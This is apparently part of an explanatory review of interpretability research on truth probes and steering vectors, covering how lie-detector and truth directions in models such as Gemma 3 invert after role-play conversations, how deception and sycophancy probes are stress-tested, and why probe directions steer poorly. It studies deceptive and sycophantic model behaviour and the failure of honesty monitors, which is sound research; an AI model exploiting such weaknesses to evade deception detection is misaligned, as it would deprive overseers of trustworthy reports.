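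### Fitting the direction

Most of the experiments used Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers had a language model write yes-no questions about basic science and about the model being tested, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?". They had it rewrite each question so that the opposite answer became correct, then removed the ambiguous ones by hand. This made "Yes" and "No" correct equally often, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting one of the words.

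The researchers gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. Supplying both answers shows how Gemma represents a wrong answer even when it would never give one itself. They used logistic regression on 90% of the questions to find the truth direction, then tested it on the rest.

They summarised the results with a margin score:

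margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here φ is the probe score, aᵢ⁺ is the correct answer to question qᵢ, and aᵢ⁻ is the wrong one. Suppose the correct and wrong answers score 3 and −2 on one question, and 2 and −1 on another. The margin is (3 − (−2)) + (2 − (−1)) = 8. If the two scores for each question swap during a conversation, the margin becomes −8, and the probe rates the wrong answers as true.

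### Opposite day

The simplest test was a scripted conversation of three exchanges. The user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. In the next two exchanges, the model answered, as scripted, that the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun. The margin on new factual questions shrank after the announcement and was negative by the end of the conversation. A direction for ethical and unethical answers flipped in the same way. Both directions also flipped in Qwen3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, although the results were noisier.

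Gemma's own answers flipped too, so the direction might have been tracking the answer expected in the conversation. In ordinary use that is nearly always the true answer, so training a probe only on ordinary questions can't separate truth from what is expected. The team therefore refitted the direction with an opposite-day version of every training question, still labelled by the real facts. The new direction had to score true answers higher even when Gemma was told to give false ones.

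### Role play

The team then tested the refitted direction on two longer conversations, replaying them as if Gemma had written them. In one, taken from earlier research, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

After both conversations, the direction still separated true from false answers about general facts. On questions about the topic of the conversation, the margin went from positive to negative. One such question was "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), and the team counts "No" as the factual answer. That label is disputable, which is one reason to give more weight to the chakras conversation, where the facts are clearer.

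The share of questions that Gemma itself answered correctly shows a similar pattern:

| Questions | No conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | |
| Chakras | 77.8% | | | 0% |

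After the chakras conversation, Gemma got every question about chakras wrong, and the probe tended to score those wrong answers as true. A researcher who checked the probe on general facts would have found no problem. Similarly, a surrogate endpoint validated in one group of patients can fail in another, but here the change happened within a single conversation.

The results on general facts were stable partly because the team chose which layer to probe by how well the direction classified those facts in several contexts, including after these conversations. But general facts kept higher margins than the topic questions at every layer from about the point where truth first became readable. The flip was also much the same when the team held the consciousness conversation with Gemma live instead of using the borrowed script.

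Contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels, did worse. Of 100 runs, the team kept the 70 whose probes classified at least 90% of general facts correctly without a preceding conversation. After a long conversation, many of these probes scored below chance even on general facts.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma flipped somewhat less than the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion one hardly changed. The smallest model may make less use of a long context. Either way, the trend is no reason to expect larger models to have steadier truth directions.

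### Arguments, corrections and stories

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few messages, the margin on consciousness questions swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma had just argued for.

The team also tested a correction by adding one exchange to the chakras conversation. In it, the user reveals that the conversation was an evaluation and asks for a review, and the model criticises its earlier answers. This single exchange moved the margin on chakra questions much of the way back, but not above zero. Unexpectedly, the margin on general-fact questions also shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

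Openly fictional stories moved the margin far less than the conversations did. It barely moved when the user asked for a story and the model wrote one about a civilisation inside the sun. It moved more when the story was about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model being tested. The direction therefore inverted when the model appeared to have made false claims in its own voice, and mentioning such claims in a story was not enough.

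Smaller shifts can come from text unrelated to the question. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, trained probes on Llama 2 7B to judge answers to school science questions. Putting relevant facts before the question raised one probe's average probability for the answers those facts supported from 0.50 to 0.78. Strings of random characters moved the score as far as the relevant facts did, and unrelated facts typically moved it about 0.9 times as far. Training the probe on examples that included relevant facts cut both ratios to between 0.5 and 0.6.

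### One steering vector, opposite effects

The results above come from activations at the answer token, when it is too late to change the answer. To test steering, Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the token just before the answer. They again used general facts with and without the opposite-day script, this time to separate questions whose answer is "Yes" from those whose answer is "No".

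With no earlier conversation, pushing along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras, as intended. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer "No". On the consciousness questions, the push had much the same effect before and after the conversation. A developer who had tested the direction only in the consciousness conversation would have wrongly concluded that it was safe to use in long chats.

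This experiment is more about whether steering is reliable than about truth. Half of the questions had "Yes" as the correct answer, so pushing the model toward "Yes" would correct some answers and make others wrong. The experiment also doesn't show whether the direction in the earlier experiments affects what Gemma writes, because the two directions come from different tokens. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this and other limits. They studied few concepts and used few conversations, because each conversation needs its own set of questions. Asking a question might itself change the role the model is playing, and they did not establish what causes the flips.

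### Role play, belief or the expected answer?

Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model is playing a role set by the conversation, and that its activations represent as true whatever fits that role. The argument between two copies of the model is good evidence for this, since a model that had really been persuaded about consciousness would not change its mind back with every message. The results with stories also fit, because telling a story doesn't mean claiming that it is true.

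If role play always inverted truth directions, though, it should do so when a model plays Charles Darwin. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past and probed false statements that each character would have believed, such as, for Darwin, that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. They scaled the scores so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

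| Change to the model | Rise in probe score of relevant false claims | Share of false claims defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper training on the character's values and worldview | 0.12 | 62% |
| Training on bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% |

Bad medical advice can make a model broadly malicious, an effect called emergent misalignment. The score in the last row is for false claims about historical atrocities, such as denials that they happened, while the defence rate covers a wider range of claims. The challenge was "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Prompting a model to play a character also had little effect on the probe, although it lowered the scores of the character's false beliefs less than those of other falsehoods.

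So a model can play a character convincingly while a probe still rates the character's false beliefs as false. The two studies' results may differ because Gemma's scripts had it assert claims about the topic of the questions over several messages, whereas Llama's character descriptions mostly set out who the character was. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Who was speaking is less likely to be the reason. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly probed statements in the user's messages and Lampinen and colleagues probed answers in the model's own voice, but moving the statements into the model's voice made little difference.

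The remaining possibility is that the direction always measured the answer expected in context rather than truth. Refitting it to work during opposite day would not rule this out, because the regression may have fitted an exception for that one script. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) offers limited support for this possibility. Its probes could predict whether a model would answer "True" or "False" even when the prompt told it to lie. But a separate probe was trained for each kind of prompt, and a probe trained only on lies can predict the answer by detecting the truth and reversing it.

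This reading overlaps with role play, since a role largely determines which answer the context calls for. The difference still affects what to do next, because better training data might fix a probe that measures the wrong thing but won't help if the model has no representation of truth that survives a change of role.

### Looking for steadier probes

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, provide the best evidence that training data is a large part of the problem. They prompted three models to answer as characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and tested earlier probes on the answers. A probe could succeed by recognising the character prompt, because only the false answers came with one. They therefore also placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt.

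A further test set truth against obedience. The prompt asked for "7+6" with the answer in square brackets, and the probe had to score the correct but disobedient "(13)" above the obedient but wrong "[11]". These are the AUROCs on Gemma 3 27B, the model that Lampinen and colleagues used:

| Training data for the probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
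| True facts, after a prompt to be honest or untruthful | 0.982 | 0.201 | 0.000 |
| Simple true and false statements in a chat | 0.735 | 0.668 | 0.035 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.885 | 0.934 | 0.989 |
| Simple statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.945 | 0.900 | 0.988 |

The probe in the first row seemed to work very well until both answers followed the same prompt. In the obedience test, it scored every obedient wrong answer above every correct one. The last row shows the team's own probe, which was also trained on questions with instructions such as "always answer with No" when the right answer was "Yes". It was the only probe that scored at least 0.9 in both character tests on all three models. It did worse on fictional worlds, falling to 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books on Gemma 3.

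These results are encouraging, but the remedy closely resembles the opposite-day training that failed to protect Gemma's direction from role play. von Klinski and colleagues tested their probe only on single questions and answers, not on the kind of conversation that caused the failure. They also suspect that other confounders remain. On Gemma 4 31B, a probe applied to the model's reply to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect in their tests for known confounders, but its AUROC was 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

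Another approach makes use of roles instead of trying to remove their influence. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, looked for a few directions that distinguish honest characters from deceptive ones, and trained probes on those alone. The method has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same questions while it plays different characters, among them a whistleblower, a fact-checker, a spin doctor and a cover-up operator.
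2. Average the activations over each character's answers, which gives one vector per character.
3. Find the three perpendicular directions, u₁, u₂ and u₃, along which these vectors vary most.
4. Reduce each new activation h to three numbers, (u₁·h, u₂·h, u₃·h), and train the probe on those.

A probe that uses only three numbers is less likely to fit quirks of its training data. The strongest direction separated the honest characters cleanly from the deceptive ones, and the model's default assistant fell near the honest group. Similar directions for sycophancy came from characters such as a flatterer and a blunt adviser.

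Mahadik and Skapars tested the probes on five datasets of deception and five of sycophancy. For most pairs of datasets, a probe trained on one did better on the other when it used the three numbers instead of the full activation. Some probes did worse on new examples from their own training dataset, as we would expect, since the three numbers leave out most of the information in the activation. Combining the deceptive and sycophantic characters also improved transfer between the two behaviours, especially where ordinary probes had transferred poorly.

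The experiments used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and none of the experiments followed a truth direction through a conversation. The three coordinates also describe the speaker more than the claim, so a sincere believer in chakras might look honest on all three while being wrong about the facts. Such a probe might still help detect when a conversation has moved the model away from its usual role. A developer could then switch off a steering vector tested only in that role.

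## Is the direction that detects truth also the one that changes answers?

A probe could keep its meaning through a whole conversation and still be a poor guide to steering. A direction can detect truth just by giving true statements higher scores than false ones, but to change answers it has to affect what the model's later layers compute. An early attempt to steer a model toward truth found that the best direction for detecting truth may not be the best one for changing answers.

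### Inference-Time Intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, worked with LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes sorted true answers from false ones far more reliably than the model produced true ones, with a gap of about 40 percentage points. The team tried to close this gap in four steps:

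1. Run each question through the model with its true and false reference answers, and record the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. Train a separate linear probe on each head. The best was 83.3% accurate on held-out examples, while many did no better than chance.
3. Keep the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, and choose a truth direction for each.
4. At every token the model writes, push the output of those heads along their directions, typically by 15 or 20 times the standard deviation of the activations along that direction.

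A model could be perfectly truthful by replying "I have no comment" to every question, so the main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, steering raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1%. On Vicuna, another such version, truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%, so the combined score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%.

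The gain on the original LLaMA was smaller. When the team used only 5% of the questions to find the directions, steering raised the combined score from 30.5% to 43.5%, while putting example questions and answers in the prompt raised it to 49.5%. Steering also raised the share of truthful answers in LLaMA's own writing from 31.6% to 49.1%. But when LLaMA was given several answers to each question, it rated a truthful one most probable for 25.7% of questions before steering and 25.9% after. On three other sets of questions, directions from TruthfulQA raised multiple-choice accuracy by 1.5 to 4.7 points.

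Li and colleagues also compared several vectors, choosing the best strength for each. The last column is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far steering moved the model's word probabilities on ordinary web text.

| Steering vector | Combined score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random direction | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 33.4% | 0.06 |
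| Probe weights | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 42.3% | 0.27 |

The probes were good at finding which heads to steer, but their weights made poor steering vectors. Steering along the mean difference gained 11.8 points, compared with only 4.3 for the probe weights. But the mean difference disturbed the model's other predictions more than four times as much, so the table doesn't show which vector would gain more at the same level of disturbance.

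### A two-dimensional example

An example shows why a probe direction can be the wrong direction for steering. Suppose each activation has two coordinates. The truth coordinate is 1 higher on average for true statements than for false ones. The other coordinate measures formality and has the same average for both classes, so the mean difference is (1, 0). Within each class, the coordinates each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so more formal sentences tend to have a higher truth coordinate whether or not they are true.

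A probe that reads only the truth coordinate has an AUROC of about 0.76, if the activations follow bell curves. It can do better by subtracting the part of that coordinate that formality predicts. The formula for the best probe direction gives

Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1/0.36) · (1, −0.8)

so the best probe points along (1, −0.8). The average scores of the two classes are still 1 apart, but the variance within each class falls from 1 to 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36. The standard deviation is now 0.6, so the gap has grown from 1 standard deviation to 1.67, and the AUROC rises to about 0.88. The probe improved by using a coordinate in which the classes don't differ. In the same way, a doctor can predict heart attacks better by taking a patient's age into account, though no treatment changes anyone's age.

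A unit push along the probe direction, which is (0.78, −0.62) when scaled to length 1, raises the truth coordinate by 0.78 and lowers the formality coordinate by 0.62. If the answers depend only on the truth coordinate, this push changes them 78% as much as a unit push along the mean difference. If accuracy also rises with the formality coordinate, and does so more than 1.25 times as strongly as with the truth coordinate, the push makes the answers worse while the probe score rises.

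The push also creates an unusual activation. Within either class, statements with higher probe scores tend to have a higher truth coordinate but the same average formality. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the probe direction shows this, giving (1 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8) = (0.36, 0). Steering, however, raises the score partly by lowering formality.

There are many directions between the probe and the mean difference. One formula covers them all:

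w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here, I is the identity matrix, so the formula adds λ to the variance of each coordinate and leaves the covariances unchanged. The larger λ is, the less the covariances affect the direction. In the example, the direction is (1, −0.8/(1 + λ)).

| λ | Direction | AUROC | Effect of a unit push on truth | Effect of a unit push on formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.8) | 0.88 | +0.78 | −0.62 |
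| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 0.84 | +0.93 | −0.37 |
| 9 | (1, −0.08) | 0.77 | +1.00 | −0.08 |
| Infinite (mean difference) | (1, 0) | 0.76 | +1.00 | 0 |

Further down the table, probing gets worse and pushing the truth coordinate gets more efficient. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, so a probe has far more ways to improve its score using variation unrelated to truth.

### Testing directions between the two

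Sadeghi and Becker tested this family of directions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, finding the directions on half the questions and testing them on the rest. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. They tried the mean difference itself and 13 values of λ, measured in units of τ, the average variance of a coordinate within a class (τ = 1 in the example above).

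To compare the directions fairly, they tested them at the same level of side effects, measured as the KL divergence that each push caused on 200 neutral sentences. A direction therefore couldn't score higher just by disturbing the model more, as the mean difference may have done in the 2023 comparison. However, pushes that disturb the model equally on neutral sentences may still disturb it unequally on the questions.

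For truthfulness, probing worked best near λ = τ, but steering worked best much closer to the mean difference. The AUROC near λ = τ was 0.96 or 0.97 in all three models. When their side effects were equal, steering along the best truth probe changed the answers 21% as much as steering along the mean difference did in Llama, 25% as much in Qwen and 64% as much in Gemma.

They measured the change as a margin, the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the most probable false one. The mean difference typically multiplied the odds of the true answer against that false one by between 1.4 and 1.8. The best probe multiplied them by about 1.07 in Llama, 1.16 in Qwen and 1.4 in Gemma. Even multiplying the odds by 1.8 would leave many wrong answers in place, such as when a false answer is three times as probable as the true one.

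The angle between the directions accounts for much of the gap. Directions near the probe end had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, so less than half of each push went along it. Those directions also disturbed neutral text less, which allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, but that didn't make up for the loss. If only the part of the push along the mean difference matters, the best probe should have had 33% to 38% of the mean difference's effect. That prediction is roughly right for Llama and Qwen and too low for Gemma.

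In Gemma, the mean-difference direction for truthfulness was close to useless as a probe, with an AUROC of just 0.596, but steering along it changed the answers about as much as steering did in Qwen.

The best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where steering along the mean difference had no effect. Probes can also detect truth at layers where steering barely works. At layer 10 of Llama, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.946, and steering along the mean difference raised the margin by 0.455. At layer 28, the AUROC was still 0.937, but the margin rose by only 0.011. The two margins aren't strictly comparable because each layer had its own side-effect budget, but that probably doesn't explain a 40-fold drop.

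The sentiment results were less stable. In the main test, the best sentiment probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better. But the probe used long extracts from reviews, while steering used a short opening followed by "Overall, the experience was". When both used the same text, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

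The size of the gap for truthfulness also depended on the set-up. Using the same question format for probing and steering, and removing an instruction from the prompt, cut the mean difference's effect in Gemma by two thirds. A direction near the best probe then steered 1.3 times as strongly as the mean difference. The best steering direction was still further toward the mean difference than the best probe was. That ordering is the robust result, but we can't expect the 21% to 64% figure to hold in other models.

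*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes a smaller comparison, covering six concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, such as refusal and the wish to survive. The mean difference steered better than a linear probe on three concepts, tied on two and did worse on one. This is consistent with a modest average advantage for the mean difference, but with 50 prompts per concept, most of the differences were only one to three answers.

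### Why a readable concept may not steer

*Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that a model's activations may contain a readable variable that has no effect on its output, so it treats a steering test as a necessary addition to a probe. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers a way to predict the result of that test. The method applies the model's final step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to an earlier layer's activations and scores how well the resulting words reflect the concept. For the continent a place belongs to, the score peaked at 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama. For whether a number is odd or even, the score stayed below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

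Truth fits this standard poorly. Steering toward "Europe" needs to make one word more probable, but steering toward truth needs to make "Canberra" more probable after one question and "Steven Spielberg" after another. An added vector has roughly the same direct effect on word probabilities whatever the question is, so it can favour the right answer to each question only if later layers combine it with what they compute about that question. This would help explain why steering toward truth did so little in Llama's last layers, where little computation remains. It may also be why Ying and colleagues' general truth direction made right answers slightly less likely.

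*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, which is to restrict the probe to the directions at each layer that have the largest effect on later computation. The restricted probes steered substantially better and lost little of their ability to detect the concept. In the two-dimensional example, this would remove the formality coordinate from the probe if later layers ignored it, but it wouldn't help if they used formality for something else.

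Some methods still use the probe to set the steering strength. *RAPTOR* (2026) steers along probe directions and chooses a strength at each layer that brings the probe's own estimate to about 0.9999. The median strength was modest, between about 4 and 12, but some cases needed 249. Raising a drug's dose until a blood test looks perfect carries the same risk. *RAPTOR* also has a language model judge the steered text without knowing which method produced it, because reaching the target probe score doesn't guarantee good writing.

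### Steering toward "unknown"

If a model holds the right answer and gives a wrong one, steering ought to be able to bring the right one out. Sadeghi and Becker used their 4,000 questions to see which wrong answers a push can change. The questions came from PopQA, a dataset of short factual questions such as who directed a film, and the models could say "I don't know". Using the five random samples for each question, they sorted the wrong first answers into groups:

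- **Reachable errors.** At least one of the five samples was correct.
- **Uncertain errors.** No sample was correct, and at most two repeated the wrong answer.
- **Confident errors.** No sample was correct, and at least four repeated the wrong answer.

They steered along a mean-difference direction for "unknown", computed as the average activation on questions where none of the six answers was correct minus the average on questions where at least one was. The table shows the rise in "I don't know" replies, in percentage points.

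| Group | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors, random push of equal side effect | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Confident errors | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The vector usefully turned many guesses into admissions of ignorance, far more often than a random push did, and lost few correct answers. But it barely changed the number of confident errors. In Llama, a push four times as strong shifted them by 40 points, but it also turned 33% of the correct answers into "I don't know". We would expect this if many confident errors come from the same kind of recall as correct answers.

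The reachable errors are the most direct evidence about hidden knowledge. Steering with the "unknown" vector corrected 11% of them in Llama, 3% in Qwen and 3% in Gemma, while a random push corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Across the three models, the vector corrected about 10 of 139 errors and the random pushes about 9. The simplest explanation is that the right and wrong answers were nearly tied, so any disturbance could change which one the model gave. Without the random pushes for comparison, a researcher might have concluded that the vector had retrieved a forgotten fact.

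This is a weak test of whether steering can retrieve knowledge, because the vector was meant to make the models abstain. The models had declined to answer most questions in its "no correct answer" group, so the vector mainly separated abstentions from correct answers. Steering the same errors along a truth direction might correct more of them. The groups are also imprecise, because a model that gives the right answer 5% of the time will miss it in all five samples 77% of the time. The models could therefore have answered some questions in the other groups correctly too. Still, the experiment sets a minimum standard for claims about hidden knowledge by requiring the chosen vector to correct more errors than a random one with the same side effect.

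Probing and steering can also work together. Sadeghi and Becker used a probe to decide which questions to steer and the mean difference to steer them. For the same loss of correct answers, this turned 29% of Llama's uncertain errors into abstentions, compared with 25% when they steered every question more gently. The figures were 25% against 12% in Qwen and 17% against 15% in Gemma. Choosing the questions using only the uncertainty of the model's first answer token worked better than the probe in Llama and about as well in Gemma, so part of this benefit doesn't require reading activations.

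### A learned direction that changed answers

The best evidence that a probe direction can affect truthfulness comes from Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*. They fitted a direction on 200 TruthfulQA questions, then added it to the residual stream of Qwen2-7B at strengths from −5 to +5 while the model wrote answers to the other 617. The error rate was 56% without steering, 61% at −5 and 52% at +5.

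The controls make this persuasive. A random direction of the same size and a random direction perpendicular to the probe each changed the error rate by less than a percentage point between the ends of the range. The team then repeated the test on five more models. The table shows how many percentage points lower the error rate was at +5 than at −5.

| Model | Learned direction | Random direction | Perpendicular direction |
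|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The learned direction beat both controls in every model, which would be unlikely if it had no effect. But if we treat the runs at +5 and −5 as independent, the standard error of each difference is nearly 3 points, so the results for Gemma and the largest Llama could be chance. In Gemma, the perpendicular control moved the error rate more than the learned direction did, but the opposite way.

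The headline figure also combines how much steering worsened the model with how much it improved it. Of the 9.1 points in Qwen2-7B, only about 4 were an improvement on the unsteered model, and only those benefit a developer who wants truer answers.

The scoring is a bigger concern. Cho and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with TruthfulQA's correct answers than with its incorrect ones. This method can misjudge a plain denial, because "Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis" and "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" share most of their words. When the team also had a language model grade 300 of Qwen2-7B's answers, its grades often disagreed with the word-overlap scores. Steering might also raise the score by making the model phrase its answers more like the reference ones. The random-direction controls don't rule this out, because a random direction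 wouldn't shift phrasing systematically.

These results are consistent with the finding that the best probe steers less than the mean difference, since a direction can have a real effect even when another has a larger one. The learned directions may also have been close to the mean difference. For the five additional models, the team used partial least squares, which looks for directions along which activations vary with the labels. With two classes, the first direction it finds is the mean difference, apart from the scaling of each coordinate.

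The study also suggests that the gap between detecting truth and changing answers can shrink. After the team reduced the activations to a handful of dimensions related to correctness, comparing an activation with the average for each class performed within 0.02 AUROC of a trained probe. In so few dimensions, there may be little irrelevant variation left for a probe to exploit.

Cho and colleagues ran two further tests that they describe as causal. In one, they erased the correctness direction from the activations, and detection fell to chance. In the other, they swapped a few dimensions between correct and incorrect examples to see whether a classifier's prediction flipped. Both tests measured what a classifier could detect in stored activations, so only the steering experiment shows an effect on what the models write.

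It is also unclear how far that effect extends beyond TruthfulQA. Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets together raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models, but the team didn't test steering on questions from a new source. Detection also dropped when a model chose its own answers. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC for Qwen2-7B was 0.957 for answers the researchers supplied and 0.688 for answers the model generated. The lower figure is more relevant to steering, which acts on text the model generates.

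### Confidence controls behaviour

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found a much larger steering effect on a related concept, confidence. They gave models difficult factual questions with four possible answers, and later added a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o's confidence before it could abstain predicted well whether it would abstain later, and much better than question difficulty did. A rise of 0.1 in confidence went with a drop of about 12 percentage points in the chance of abstaining.

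To test whether confidence causes this behaviour, they steered Gemma 3 27B. Their vector was the average activation on 25 questions where Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, minus the average on 25 where that preference was weak or absent. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the vector reflected differences in confidence rather than accuracy.

On 500 new questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering. The strongest push toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Combining these rates with the accuracy of the answers Gemma gave, we can work out what happened to every 100 questions:

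| Outcome per 100 questions | Toward low confidence | Toward high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 66.5 | 7.0 |
| Answered correctly | 19.8 | 49.9 |
| Answered wrongly | 13.7 | 43.1 |
| Accuracy when answering | 59.2% | 53.7% |

Few steering experiments show such strong control over what a model does. The team also used a mediation analysis to try to establish how the vector works. Like Prentice's condition for a biomarker, this analysis tests whether the treatment still affects the outcome after accounting for an intermediate step. The team attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the other options, and 26% to a change in how confidence translates into a decision.

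Those percentages are best read with some caution. The direct effect that remained after accounting for both steps was 39% of the total, so the shares add up to more than 100%, though the team explains that they need not sum to 100% in this kind of model. The analysis is also close to circular, because Gemma abstains when abstaining is the most probable option, and the confidence measure includes the probability of abstaining. The steering result doesn't depend on this analysis.

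However, Gemma's confidence was a poor predictor of whether its answers to these questions were correct. Its activations just before answering predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. Kumaran and colleagues found no information about correctness in those activations that helped predict abstention beyond confidence itself. They concluded that confidence drives the decision to abstain, without privileged access to whether the answer is right.

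Only about half of the additional answers were correct, so the value of the push depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, Gemma's net score per 100 questions was 6.1 at the low-confidence end and 6.8 at the high-confidence end. The score barely changed even though the model's behaviour changed by nearly 60 points. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm, as it might in medicine, the push toward high confidence made the model considerably worse.

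## Can sycophancy enter the probe, and can steering remove it?

In most conversations, the true answer is also the one the user wants to hear. A vector found from such conversations may push a model toward agreement as well as truth, and a vector meant to remove agreement may also make the model less truthful. A probe can pick up agreement from its labels and training examples. Methods that use no labels can pick it up too, because they find whatever stands out most.

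### When the right answer is also the approved one

The simplest problem arises when people label the answers they like instead of checking which ones are true. A probe trained on those labels would learn which answers people approve of. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which training on human ratings made models more convincing without making them more accurate.

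Accurate labels don't fully solve this. Suppose a researcher collects conversations in which the user states a view, and records the model's activation for both the true and the false answer. Each activation has two coordinates. The truth coordinate is +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one. The agreement coordinate is +2 if the answer agrees with the user and −2 if it doesn't, because we assume that agreement leaves a larger trace. If a share r of the users are wrong, the mean difference between true and false answers is

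(2, 4(1 − 2r))

| Share of users who are wrong | Mean difference | Score of a true answer that contradicts the user | Score of a false answer that agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (2, 4) | −6 | +6 |
| 10% | (2, 3.2) | −4.4 | +4.4 |
| 37.5% | (2, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | (2, 0) | +2 | −2 |

When 10% of users are wrong, the vector scores the true answer above the false one in 90% of conversations, so it would look accurate on similar data. In the other 10%, it scores the sycophantic answer higher. Steering along the vector would move the agreement coordinate 1.6 times as far as the truth coordinate.

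Logistic regression would pick up less of the agreement signal than the mean difference, because the truth coordinate separates the two classes perfectly and agreement does not once some users are wrong. The mean difference is often the better steering vector, but it includes agreement whenever agreement correlates with truth. The researcher can remove that correlation by making the users wrong half the time.

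### When a method finds whatever stands out

Balancing the users so that half are wrong doesn't help a method that ignores labels. In the example, agreement varies more than truth, so a search for the direction of greatest variation would still find agreement.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is supposed to avoid this by requiring the probe to give opposite verdicts on opposite answers. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this requirement doesn't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of the questions, and let h be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of

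[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The loss is zero whatever the property is. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) similarly argues that we would expect this kind of consistency from every binary variable. But the proof shows only that such probes exist, and a linear probe trained on real activations might still find truth.

The team at Google DeepMind therefore tested what CCS and two other unsupervised methods find in practice. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and trained 50 probes with each method from different random starting points. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes instead detected perfectly which word had been added.

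They then replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt included Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and her opinion that the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised probes now predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict whether the review was positive. Logistic regression with correct labels still worked well. We would expect this because Alice was wrong about half the time, as in the last row of the table above.

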